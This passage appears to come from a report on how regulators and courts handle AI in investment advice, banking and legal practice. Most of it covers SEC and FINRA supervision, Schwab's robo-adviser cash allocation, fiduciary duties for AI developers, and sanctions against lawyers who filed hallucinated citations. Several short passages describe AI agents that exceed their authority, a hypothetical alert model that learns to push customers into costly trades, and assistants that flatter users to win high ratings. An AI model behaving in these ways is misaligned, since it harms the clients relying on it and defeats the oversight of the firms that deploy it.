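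The two cases show that an adviser can breach its duty without hiding anything. The SEC charged the AXA Rosenberg companies with fraud, but it charged Two Sigma with breaching its fiduciary duties by leaving a known weakness in place. Two Sigma's penalty, part of which was for the whistleblower violation, was about 55 percent of its clients' loss, compared with about 12 percent for AXA Rosenberg. Both cases settled, so no court decided whether the SEC had interpreted the duty correctly.

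Neither firm was using generative AI, but a deployment of a language model can easily have Two Sigma's weakness. The model's standing instructions on how to treat clients may sit in a file that many employees can edit, and a one-line change could alter thousands of recommendations.

### What FINRA suggests for generative AI and agents

Brokers are regulated by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body that the SEC oversees. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to run a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law. FINRA applies the rule to AI tools whether the firm built or bought them.

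FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, described how firms might supervise generative AI. Before using a tool, firms could have business and technical staff approve each use and test the tool for privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy. Once it is running, they could log prompts and outputs, track which version of the model produced them, and have people check the results. The report creates no new legal obligations, but a broker that does none of this will struggle to explain to an examiner why its supervision was reasonable.

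The same report discussed AI agents separately. It warned that an agent might act without anyone checking its work, go beyond what its user intended or had authority to do, or take steps that are hard to reconstruct. It also warned that a badly designed reward function, the measure that a system learns to maximize, could lead an agent to decisions that harm investors. Financial regulators have rarely addressed the alignment of the model itself in this way. FINRA's suggestions, however, were about the controls around the model: restricting what an agent can do, monitoring its access to systems and data, tracking its actions, and deciding where a person must step in.

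FINRA published its next report on December 7, 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. That is about 800 of roughly 3,200 firms. The real number may be higher because firms report their own use.

The new report is more specific about agents. According to Almazora, its suggested safeguards include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. FINRA also suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems altogether. An agent could then prepare a trade for a customer, but an employee would have to enter it. This is stricter than just requiring a person to be involved, because an agent without access cannot place the trade even if the employee is careless.

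### What SEC examiners ask

The SEC's Division of Examinations inspects advisers and brokers and publishes its priorities each year. An examination starts with requests for information and can end in a deficiency letter, which lists the problems staff found. Examiners can also refer their findings to the enforcement staff. WilmerHale's *New Handbook, Familiar Playbook* (2026) describes a new SEC handbook on the examination process as mostly familiar.

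According to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Releases Its 2026 Examination Priorities* (2025), SEC examiners planned to check in fiscal 2026 whether firms had adequate policies to monitor and supervise their use of AI, and whether firms described their AI accurately. The second check concerns AI washing. A summary on LexBlog adds that a firm's operations and controls should match what it has told investors. For example, if an adviser tells clients that a person reviews every automated recommendation, an examiner can ask who reviewed the recommendations made on a given day.

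The SEC's fiscal 2027 priorities came out on October 23, 2026. They refer to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order of September 29 required federal agencies to use that name, but the label covers the same tools as before, including quite simple ones. The SEC (2026) lists these technologies among its areas of focus, together with advisers' fiduciary obligations, recommendations and compliance programs. Last year's document stressed what firms said about their AI, while the new one puts more weight on defenses against AI-enabled threats, such as a cloned voice ordering an urgent transfer, according to Morrison Foerster (cited in Hunter).

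*SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that examiners will still test how advisers build recommendations, including whether a product's costs, liquidity, volatility and time horizon fit the client. A firm whose model drafted the recommendation has to answer the same questions, which will be hard if it can produce only the model's final paragraph.

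The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) is weak evidence of what the law requires, since it carries a disclaimer that it represents the views of staff and has no legal force. The SEC's Division of Examinations covers more than 34,000 registrants, far too many to examine closely every year. Its reach may grow because it plans to use AI in its own examinations. Hunter quotes a law firm's view that examiners with these tools "may simply find more", even if their priorities stay the same.

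### Bank guidance that leaves out the newest systems

Banks have had detailed guidance on models since 2011, when the Federal Reserve issued a supervisory letter called SR 11-7 jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Banks had to keep an inventory of their models and validate them, which meant:

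- checking that the design made sense for its purpose;
- monitoring whether the model still worked as conditions changed;
- comparing its predictions with what actually happened.

SR 11-7 also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by competent people with enough independence and influence to force changes. Advisers' general duties do not explicitly require this. The Two Sigma case shows why such a requirement matters, since staff identified the weakness but nobody made the firm act on it.

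In April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The new guidance still covers conventional models, including many that use machine learning, but excludes generative AI and AI agents. In a footnote to its later framework for examiners, the OCC likewise limits its Bulletin 2026-13 to "non-generative and non-agentic" models.

SR 26-2 can cover one part of a process and exclude the rest. Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to score payments for fraud, a language model to summarize the suspicious ones, and an agent to freeze accounts. SR 26-2 covers only the statistical model, although the agent can do a customer more immediate harm. The bank must still manage the other two under its general obligations to control operational and compliance risk, but it has less idea of what its examiner will accept.

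The agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, which would gather evidence from banks and the public before the agencies decided what to do. Since then, they have acted mostly through examinations. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that examiners had begun asking about AI during routine visits. By October, six unnamed people had described a wider effort by banking regulators to contain AI risks, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

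State supervisors, who oversee about 79 percent of US banks, went further in public. Their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general took their concerns to Congress. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their position with that of the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance.

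The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with a bulletin titled *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate generative AI and agents. The framework groups sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. An examiner might ask what an agent is permitted to do, what would happen if it failed, who is accountable, and what evidence shows that the controls still work.

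The framework's most useful idea is that the strength of the controls could depend more on the consequences of failure and how much authority the bank has given the system than on its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. A bank that reserved its strictest tests for its most advanced models could therefore test the riskier system too lightly.

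But almost all of the framework describes what banks "could" do and what examiners "may" consider. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks. It shows banks which questions they will face but gives little indication of which answers are sufficient. It also gives customers little direct help, since a person harmed by a bank's agent cannot sue merely because the bank ignored guidance to examiners.

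### How much a clean sample proves

FINRA suggests having people check a system's outputs, and the OCC's framework lists human oversight among the possible controls, but neither requires a firm to check any particular number. Suppose a firm's model produces 50,000 outputs a year, such as draft recommendations or replies to customers. Staff pick 300 at random, review them carefully and find no errors. The model could still make hundreds of errors a year. An error rate of 1% would mean 500 errors, and a random sample of 300 outputs would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

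The sample supports a weaker conclusion. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that 300 random outputs contain no errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that the sample fails to rule out at 95 percent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent.

Dividing three by the number of outputs reviewed gives a quick approximation. At an error rate of 1 percent, the firm would produce about 500 faulty outputs a year. The true number may be far lower, but the review is not enough evidence to promise that.

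| Outputs reviewed, with no error found | Error rate not ruled out | Errors in 50,000 outputs | Review time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | About 500 | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 150 | 167 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 50 | 500 hours |

Whether 500 errors are acceptable depends on what they are. The firm could accept 500 clumsy sentences in internal notes, but 500 errors in recommendations to move retirement savings could give 500 clients a claim. No SEC or FINRA rule sets a tolerable error rate, so a firm should choose one before it sees the results and write down its reasons.

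The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only four in five, the same clean sample is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.2 percent, or some 620 faulty outputs. Reviewers may well catch a smaller share after seeing 200 correct drafts in a row.

A random sample can also include too few of the clients who matter most. Suppose 2,000 of the 50,000 outputs concern people about to retire. A sample of 300 would include only about 12 of them, and 12 clean results are compatible with an error rate of 22 percent in that group, or about 440 bad recommendations. The firm should draw a separate, larger sample from its riskiest outputs, even if it reviews fewer of the rest. And if the vendor updates the model in June, a May review of 300 outputs is weak evidence about what clients receive in July.

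## Conflicts of interest and what clients must be told

A system can make few errors and still favor the firm that runs it. For example, a model might recommend only suitable funds but always pick the one that pays the firm most. A reviewer who checked each recommendation for suitability would find nothing wrong, because the problem concerns the duty of loyalty rather than the duty of care.

### How a system comes to favor the firm

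Software can learn to favor a firm when its objective only partly matches what is good for the client. For example, a broker that earns money on each trade might use a model to choose which alerts each customer of its app receives. The programmers set the model to maximize how often customers respond. After trying thousands of alerts, the model learns that some customers trade whenever a share they own falls sharply, and it sends them more alerts about such falls. These customers trade more, pay more in costs and may sell at bad moments. No employee decided to exploit them, and the programmers may not know it is happening.

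In *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), the SEC described two other causes. An algorithm can drift toward investments that are more profitable for the firm, or the firm can train it on data already biased toward those investments, such as recommendations from years when staff earned bonuses for selling in-house funds. Deleting the bonuses from the data would not solve the problem, because the recommendations would still reflect the bonuses.

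An adviser's good intentions do not excuse a failure to disclose a conflict of interest. In *Capital Gains*, the Supreme Court was concerned with any interest that might incline an adviser, "consciously or unconsciously", to give advice that was not disinterested. It also held that the SEC need not prove intent to injure the client. A firm therefore has to examine what goal it optimizes its AI system for, and whether it profits when the system meets that goal at a client's expense.

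### Removing a conflict or disclosing it

An adviser can remove a conflict, for instance by refusing payments from fund companies or removing the firm's revenue from its AI model's objective. Otherwise it must disclose the conflict fully and obtain informed consent. Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation, the disclosure must be specific enough for the client to understand the conflict and decide whether to accept it. An adviser that has a conflict cannot just warn that it "may" have one. If the conflict is too complex to explain to a particular client, the adviser must eliminate it or reduce it until it can explain what remains. A client who consents is still entitled to advice in her best interest.

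These conditions are hard to meet with a system that learns. A firm cannot describe a conflict it has not found, and a description written when the client opened her account may be wrong after the system's next update. The conflict may also differ between clients, as it does in the trading app.

### Schwab's cash allocation

The main American case about loyalty and automated advice concerns Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser that Charles Schwab advertised as having no advisory or hidden fees. It kept part of each client's account in cash, which Schwab moved to an affiliated bank. The bank lent the cash out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid to clients.

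In *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the SEC announced a settlement with three Schwab companies over their disclosures from March 2015 to November 2018. Schwab had told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their robo-adviser portfolios, but the SEC's enforcement director said the amount was "decided by how much money the company wanted to make". Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions clients would earn less by holding the cash, at the same level of risk.

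The companies paid $187 million, made up of about $52 million in disgorgement and interest and a $135 million penalty. The money was to go to harmed clients. The companies neither admitted nor denied the findings. Charles Schwab said in *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* that it had addressed the matters years earlier.

People chose this cash allocation, so the case does not show software acquiring a conflict by itself. It is still useful for judging software that does, because the violations listed in the SEC's summary of the proceeding are based on what Schwab told clients and on its compliance policies. The SEC did not forbid robo-advisers to hold cash at an affiliated bank, so another firm could use the same design if it told clients plainly that it profits from the cash and expects them to earn less in most markets.

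Suppose a client has $100,000, her investments return 6 percent a year, cash pays 0.5 percent, and the program keeps 10 percent of the account in cash, rebalancing once a year. The cost of the cash allocation depends on where the first $10,000 would otherwise have gone.

| Alternative to cash | Assumed return | Cost in the first year | Cost after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk bonds | 3% | $250 | About $4,100 |
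| The same mix as the rest of the account | 6% | $550 | About $9,100 |

The comparison with bonds is fairer, because investing the cash in the same mix as the rest of the account would also expose the client to more risk. If her investments fell by 20 percent in a year, holding the $10,000 in cash would save her about $2,000. But even the $250 difference from bonds equals an advisory fee of 0.25 percent on an account advertised as having no such fee. A bank that lent the $10,000 at 3 percent would keep the same $250, before its own costs.

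Few people would sue over $250 a year, so three clients brought a class action against Schwab. According to InvestmentNews, they claimed that holding the cash had cost investors as much as $500 million in market gains. A federal judge dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit (2023) affirmed under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, which bars many class actions that use state law to allege deception in securities trading. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Schwab had been disloyal. Clients with small individual losses therefore depended on the SEC.

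### The SEC's proposal on predictive technology

The SEC's July 2023 proposal would have reached further than the Schwab case. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, outlined it in his *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*. A firm would have had to check the technology it used with investors for conflicts, identify any interaction that put its own interest ahead of theirs, eliminate or neutralize the conflict, and keep records of its compliance.

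The SEC did not want firms to rely on disclosure. Because the systems use large datasets and learn each investor's behavior, an accurate disclosure might have to be long, technical and constantly changing. The SEC suggested that firms could instead measure a conflict by testing. For example, a firm could run the same client profiles through its model once with data on what each fund pays the firm and once without it. If the recommendations changed, the payments would be influencing the advice.

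The proposal also covered design features that are not advice, such as alerts that prompt people to trade. A professional game designer had told the SEC that trading apps drew him from long-term investing into day trading, and that friends who used them talked "more like gamblers than actual investors". His account is an anecdote, but it describes a harm that a rule limited to recommendations could miss.

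Opponents said the proposal would burden firms and discourage innovation, according to Cohen Milstein's *Two Administrations, Two Divergent Approaches in Regulating Investment Advisors' AI Use* (2025). The proposal's wording also supports WSGR's objection about spreadsheets, because the definition quoted in *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations* included any "algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method or process". A narrower definition could have answered this objection without again allowing firms to cure conflicts by disclosing them.

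The SEC withdrew the proposal on June 12, 2025, along with thirteen others. The SEC (2025) said that it did not intend to issue final rules and would issue a new proposal if it decided to act. According to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Clears Unfinished Rulemakings from Regulatory Agenda* (2025), the withdrawn proposals included one on advisers' outsourcing, which could have affected firms that buy their models from vendors.

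An adviser's existing duty of loyalty still applies to whatever its software recommends. Brokers must have policies to identify conflicts in their recommendations to retail customers, and to disclose, mitigate or eliminate those conflicts. The withdrawal matters most for a broker's alerts and design features that do not amount to a recommendation. Fraud laws still cover these alerts and features, but no rule requires the broker to test whether they serve its customers.

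Proskauer's *Risk #3* (2026) predicts that the SEC will now examine AI mainly under the duty of care, by asking whether an adviser understood, tested and supervised its tool. This approach could reveal a conflict of interest if the adviser's tests check for one, but an adviser that tests only for accuracy could conclude that a biased model works well.

### What advisers' brochures disclose about AI

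Registered advisers describe their services, conflicts and risks in Form ADV Part 2A, known as the brochure. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *AI use and risk disclosure by investment advisers*, measured how often brochures mention AI. They divided 16,223 advisers into eight groups by type and size and drew 50 at random from each. Of those 400 firms, 388 had a usable brochure.

A language model, GPT-4o, labeled the brochures using definitions fixed in advance. The labels covered AI in the investment process, AI in operations or client service, AI as a risk, statements that the firm did not use AI, and named AI products. The model labeled 23.7 percent of the brochures as disclosing some use of AI and 27.6 percent as describing AI as a risk. Seventy-seven brochures did both, 30 mentioned only risk, and 15 mentioned only use.

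Chincholikar and Chawla showed that other reasonable ways of counting give very different figures:

| What counts | Advisers included | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase "artificial intelligence" | Wealth and retail advisers, weighted to match the population | 9.9% |
| Any disclosed use of AI | Wealth and retail advisers, weighted | 13.1% |
| Any disclosed use of AI | All advisers in the sample | 23.7% |
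| Any mention, including risks and non-use | All advisers in the sample | 31.7% |

The disclosure rate depends on which advisers are counted, because large firms and managers of private funds disclose using AI more often. Among the largest private-fund advisers, 56 percent disclosed some use, compared with 8.7 percent of the smallest wealth and retail advisers. Searching for a particular phrase misses firms that write "machine learning" instead, and it includes firms that mention AI only as a risk to the companies they invest in.

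The classifier also made mistakes. People who checked a sample agreed with about 76 percent of the brochures it had marked as disclosing AI use, and it had found about 81 percent of the brochures they would have marked. These errors nearly cancel out, so correcting for both only lowers the estimate from 23.7 percent to about 22 percent (23.7 × 0.76 ÷ 0.81).

The other three-quarters of advisers are not necessarily hiding something. An industry survey found that 63 percent of firms were using or piloting AI, but it covered different firms and counted internal experiments that a brochure need not mention. The 23.7 percent figure also does not measure loyalty, because a brochure could count as disclosing AI without revealing that the firm earns more when clients follow the model's advice. In *RIAs flag AI risk in Form ADV more often than they admit*, Green (2026) reports the researchers' advice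 that firms keep an inventory of where they use each tool, which would help a firm find its conflicts.

### What doctors and lawyers must tell people

Lawyers and doctors generally have to disclose their use of AI when it matters to a decision the client or patient must make, though some states now require more. Under Formal Opinion 512 (2024) of the American Bar Association, whose model ethics rules most states have adapted, a lawyer must answer truthfully if a client asks about her use of generative AI. She should also consult the client if the AI's output will influence a significant decision, for example if she relies on it to predict the outcome of a lawsuit. She needs informed consent before putting the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and standard wording in an engagement letter is not enough.

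Hourly billing creates a conflict of interest for lawyers, because a lawyer who uses an AI tool to cut a five-hour task to one hour earns less. She cannot bill for the four hours saved, and under the opinion she must tell the client about the tool if it affects the basis of the fee. The opinion is advisory, but state disciplinary authorities enforce similar duties.

A doctor's duty to disclose comes mainly from the law of informed consent, which concerns the risks of treatment and the reasonable alternatives. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* (2015), doctors in the United Kingdom must disclose risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Some American states use a similar test, while others ask what a reasonable physician would disclose. A patient might well want to know that software had chosen her drug dose without a doctor's review, but she would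 probably care less that software had sharpened her scan. Under the physician's test, a patient who sued could struggle to win if few doctors mention AI to their patients. She would usually also have to show that she, or a reasonable patient, would have refused the treatment if told.

Some states have added specific disclosure rules. California requires health providers to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical condition and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. Under these rules, patients do not have to argue about whether AI use was material, but they do not learn from a notice that AI was involved how reliable the AI is or whether the clinic profits from its recommendations.

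### Whether developers owe their users loyalty

Some scholars argue that a chatbot's developer should owe fiduciary duties to people who consult it directly. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, made an influential version of this argument in 2016. People confide in doctors and lawyers because they need help, and they cannot check what happens to the information, so the law forbids professionals to use it against them. Balkin argued that online companies collect similar information and invite similar trust. He called these companies *information fiduciaries* and proposed that they owe users similar but narrower duties. They could still sell advertising, but could not use what they know to manipulate people.

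Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, applies fiduciary theory to AI assistants that people use over long periods. He starts from the developer's control over the system, the user's inability to protect herself, and her growing reliance on it. He also requires that the developer have undertaken to act for the user, since an employer has similar control over an employee without being her fiduciary. He finds this undertaking in the design, because a company that builds an assistant to seem attentive and concerned invites the user to rely on it. He thinks a general-purpose assistant can meet these conditions once someone has used it for months and given it personal information.

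Lange distinguishes three kinds of measure that a developer might optimize:

- **User benefit.** Optimizing for signals that the user is better off creates no conflict.
- **Satisfaction.** People may rate flattery highly, so relying on ratings is first a failure of care. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows of the problem and leaves it alone because a correction would reduce engagement.
- **Engagement tied to revenue.** The developer profits when the user stays, whether or not staying is good for her. This is a conflict of interest even if no user is harmed.

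A developer with this conflict must eliminate it, neutralize it or stop the conflicted activity. To neutralize it, Lange recommends separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design training and evaluation. He also recommends independent review and records of how they make decisions. He doubts this will always work, because engagement may be part of what the model learned to produce. He thinks a warning about flattery at sign-up is inadequate, since users forget it or assume the current answer is an exception.

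Lange's argument is philosophical, and courts have not adopted it. Its weakest step is treating the product's design as an undertaking. A judge might see a friendly tone as ordinary product design, especially if the terms of service tell users not to rely on the answers. Lange replies that fiduciary law can recognize an undertaking despite a contractual disclaimer, but a claimant would still have to persuade a court that there was one.

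Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a more basic objection to Balkin's proposal in 2019. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. If a company earns more by holding users' attention, its directors cannot put users first without sacrificing profit. Doctors also have financial conflicts, but Khan and Pozen argued that the conflict is the core of the business for a platform funded by targeted advertising. They doubted that anyone could enforce such duties across so many users, and feared that the fiduciary label would displace stronger reforms, such as changing the business model or breaking up dominant companies.

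Balkin replied that directors must pursue profit within the law. If a statute required a company to be loyal to its users, shareholders could not insist that it break the statute, just as they cannot insist that it ignore wage laws. Investment advice supports his argument, since Schwab has shareholders and its advisory subsidiaries still owe fiduciary duties to clients. Lange responds by narrowing the proposal to long-term use of assistants and offering it to supplement regulation and competition policy.

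Balkin's reply answers the claim that the two duties are legally incompatible, but it does not remove the financial pressure to favor shareholders. At Schwab, that pressure was strong enough to influence how much cash clients held. Replacing advertising with subscriptions would change the pressure but not end it, because a subscription company also profits when users stay. The SEC could act against Schwab because it had access to the firm's internal analyses. If a statute made developers fiduciaries without giving an agency similar access, users would have to prove conflicts they cannot see.

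## How lawyers must check what a system produces

Clients can rarely see a conflict of interest inside a model, but anyone with a legal database can check in a minute whether a case exists. Lawyers have still filed hundreds of papers with hallucinated citations, which refer to cases, quotations or sources that an AI system invented. Judges have punished these lawyers under rules older than generative AI, and the decisions show in detail how a technology-neutral duty applies to it.

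### The rules behind a lawyer's signature

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applies the association's model conduct rules to generative AI. In federal trial courts, lawyers must also comply with Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs what they certify by signing a court filing.

| Duty | Source | What it requires for an AI-assisted brief |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Model Rule 1.1 | Understand broadly what the tool does well and badly, and verify its output |
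| Candor to the court | Model Rule 3.3 | Never knowingly misstate the law, correct any misstatement, and disclose binding authority for the other side |
| Supervision | Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3 | Set a firm policy on AI and make sure that staff follow it |
| Reasonable fees | Model Rule 1.5 | Bill only for time actually spent |
| Reasonable inquiry | Federal Rule 11 | Before signing, investigate whether the law supports the argument |

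An honest mistake can violate some of these rules and not others. A lawyer who believes that an invented case is real does not violate the candor rule until she learns the truth and fails to correct the brief. But she may already have violated Rule 11 by signing the brief without a reasonable inquiry.

Under Opinion 512, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts need not read every contract, provided she has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. Checking a sample is not enough for citations in a brief, because one fake can be enough for a sanction, and if one of 30 authorities is fake, a random check of ten will miss it two times out of three.

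The lawyer can charge for checking. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering information into a drafting tool may bill for those 15 minutes and for the time she takes to review the draft. She generally may not bill a client for learning to use a tool she will use for all her clients.

Some courts have added specific rules. Florida's Supreme Court changed the state's court rules to require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it. Both courts expect lawyers to do the same checking, but Florida's rules state that duty explicitly.

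### Checking one brief

In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge Bush (2026) listed more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in briefs that two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, filed in the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the court did not expressly find that AI had produced them. A careful check would catch both kinds of error whether or not AI produced them.

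1. **Confirm that the authority exists.** Look up the citation in a legal database and match the name, court and date. One *Whiting* brief cited *Jones v. Hamilton County* at a page that belongs to an unfair competition case from a different court. The Sixth Circuit had decided a real case called *Jones v. Hamilton County*, so a search for the name alone might have seemed to confirm the citation.
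2. **Compare each quotation with the original.** The same brief attributed three quotations to *Fox v. Vice*, a real Supreme Court decision that contains none of them.
3. **Read the case to see whether it supports the point.** The brief cited *Jones* for the claim that people without lawyers are exempt from a certain sanctions statute. In the real *Jones*, the court had upheld sanctions under that statute.
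4. **Check that the case is still good law.** A citator, a service that tracks how later decisions treat a case, will show whether a higher court has reversed or overruled it.
5. **Check factual claims against the record.** Another *Whiting* claim, that citizens had to park on highways, cited a paragraph of the complaint that did not contain it.
6. **Record who checked.** A named person initials and dates each entry on a list of authorities, and checks again if anyone edits the passage before filing.

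Checking a brief with 30 authorities takes five hours at ten minutes per authority. If AI cut the drafting from twenty hours to two, the lawyer would still save thirteen hours.

Lawyers must check a draft against a source independent of the system that wrote it, because a chatbot that invented a case may also confirm that the case is real or generate a fake opinion. Output from products sold to lawyers needs checking too. A 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library found that legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. The tools have changed since, but the Sixth Circuit warned in *United States v. Farris* (April 2026) that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal providers. A lawyer in that case admitted using CoCounsel, a product sold with the legal database Westlaw.

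Judges increasingly want the lawyer who signs a filing to check it personally. In July 2026, a California appeals court held that lawyers have a non-delegable duty to personally verify all their legal authorities. According to Daily Journal's *Another attorney sanctioned for failing to check AI-generated work* (2026), the court ordered Carlton Floyd to pay $1,500 over a brief with fabricated quotations and other AI-generated errors. A duty to verify personally is stricter than an ordinary non-delegable duty, which someone else may perform. A partner who signs a brief should therefore check the authorities herself, even if an associate has already done so.

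Signing a brief in a hurry does not excuse a lawyer from responsibility for its errors, though it may reduce the penalty. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a local lawyer received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that the local lawyer and two colleagues had broken conduct rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on the colleagues only.

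None of these steps will reveal what a draft leaves out. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) includes "arguments that quietly hurt the client" among AI's mistakes. A brief can cite thirty real cases accurately and still omit the client's best defense, and only a lawyer who knows the subject is likely to notice.

### What courts have done since 2023

The first prominent American case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. His lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge found bad faith and ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*,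 they also had to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

Later penalties have varied widely, often because of what the lawyer did after someone noticed the error. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes or summarizes the orders in these four cases:

| Case | Sanction | What counted against the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, November 2023 | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served | He found the fakes before a hearing, did not alert the court, and falsely blamed an intern |
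| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204.38 | A "correction" deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supported |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | $2,500 | She was not forthcoming and did not accept responsibility |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court | They did not disclose their AI use or apologize when they filed a correction |

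The Oregon total is the largest that Vaquill AI found for any American case involving a lawyer, and it is far from typical. Of 587 American entries involving lawyers in October 2026, only 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar, and the median of those payments was $3,000. These amounts combine fines with awards of the other side's legal fees, so an amount may be large only because those fees were high.

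Published totals for the sanctions in *Whiting*, decided on March 13, 2026, differ. The Sixth Circuit fined Irion and Egli $15,000 each for all three appeals combined. It also ordered them to pay the other side's reasonable legal fees for those appeals and twice that side's costs. Reddick (2026), in *6th Circuit Court Of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions For Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*, reports that the other side claimed $26,315.09 in fees and no costs. If the court granted that claim in full, the total would be $56,315.09. Reddick's own total is $116,315.09 because she counts a fine of $45,000 for each lawyer, apparently multiplying $15,000 by three appeals.

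The Sixth Circuit could not use Rule 11, which covers trial courts. The equivalent rule for appeals allows only fees and costs, so the judges imposed the fines under their inherent authority, which required a finding of bad faith. They had ordered the lawyers to supply the cited cases and explain whether they had used AI. The lawyers replied that the order was void because a clerk had signed it, and accused the court of harassment. Both lawyers had earlier been disciplined for lack of candor. Bush also wrote that smaller fines "have plainly been inadequate", given the steady stream of similar cases.

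Courts have also imposed non-financial sanctions. In September 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). A Florida appeals court fined a lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations and referred him to the state bar (Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*).

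A court may penalize a lawyer but not his firm if the firm has a sound policy. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm.

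### England's *Ayinde* ruling

England's leading decision is *Ayinde v Haringey*, in which the High Court considered two cases together in June 2025. In one, a barrister seeking housing for a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, an £89 million claim against a bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI.

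The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It thought the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them, partly because she was very junior. A different judge had already ordered her and the law center that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The court also warned managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers that they must take practical steps to make lawyers comply with their duties when using AI, and that judges in future cases will ask whether they did.

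The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge. A crown prosecutor also cited an invented case in the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search. If so, a rule that covers only chatbots would not have applied to that search.

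### When the other side misses the fake

Some American judges now expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations as well as their own. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* traces the trend to *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in September 2025. The court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations. It found the appeal frivolous but refused to award the opposing party its legal fees, because that party's lawyers had not alerted the court to the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them only from the judges.

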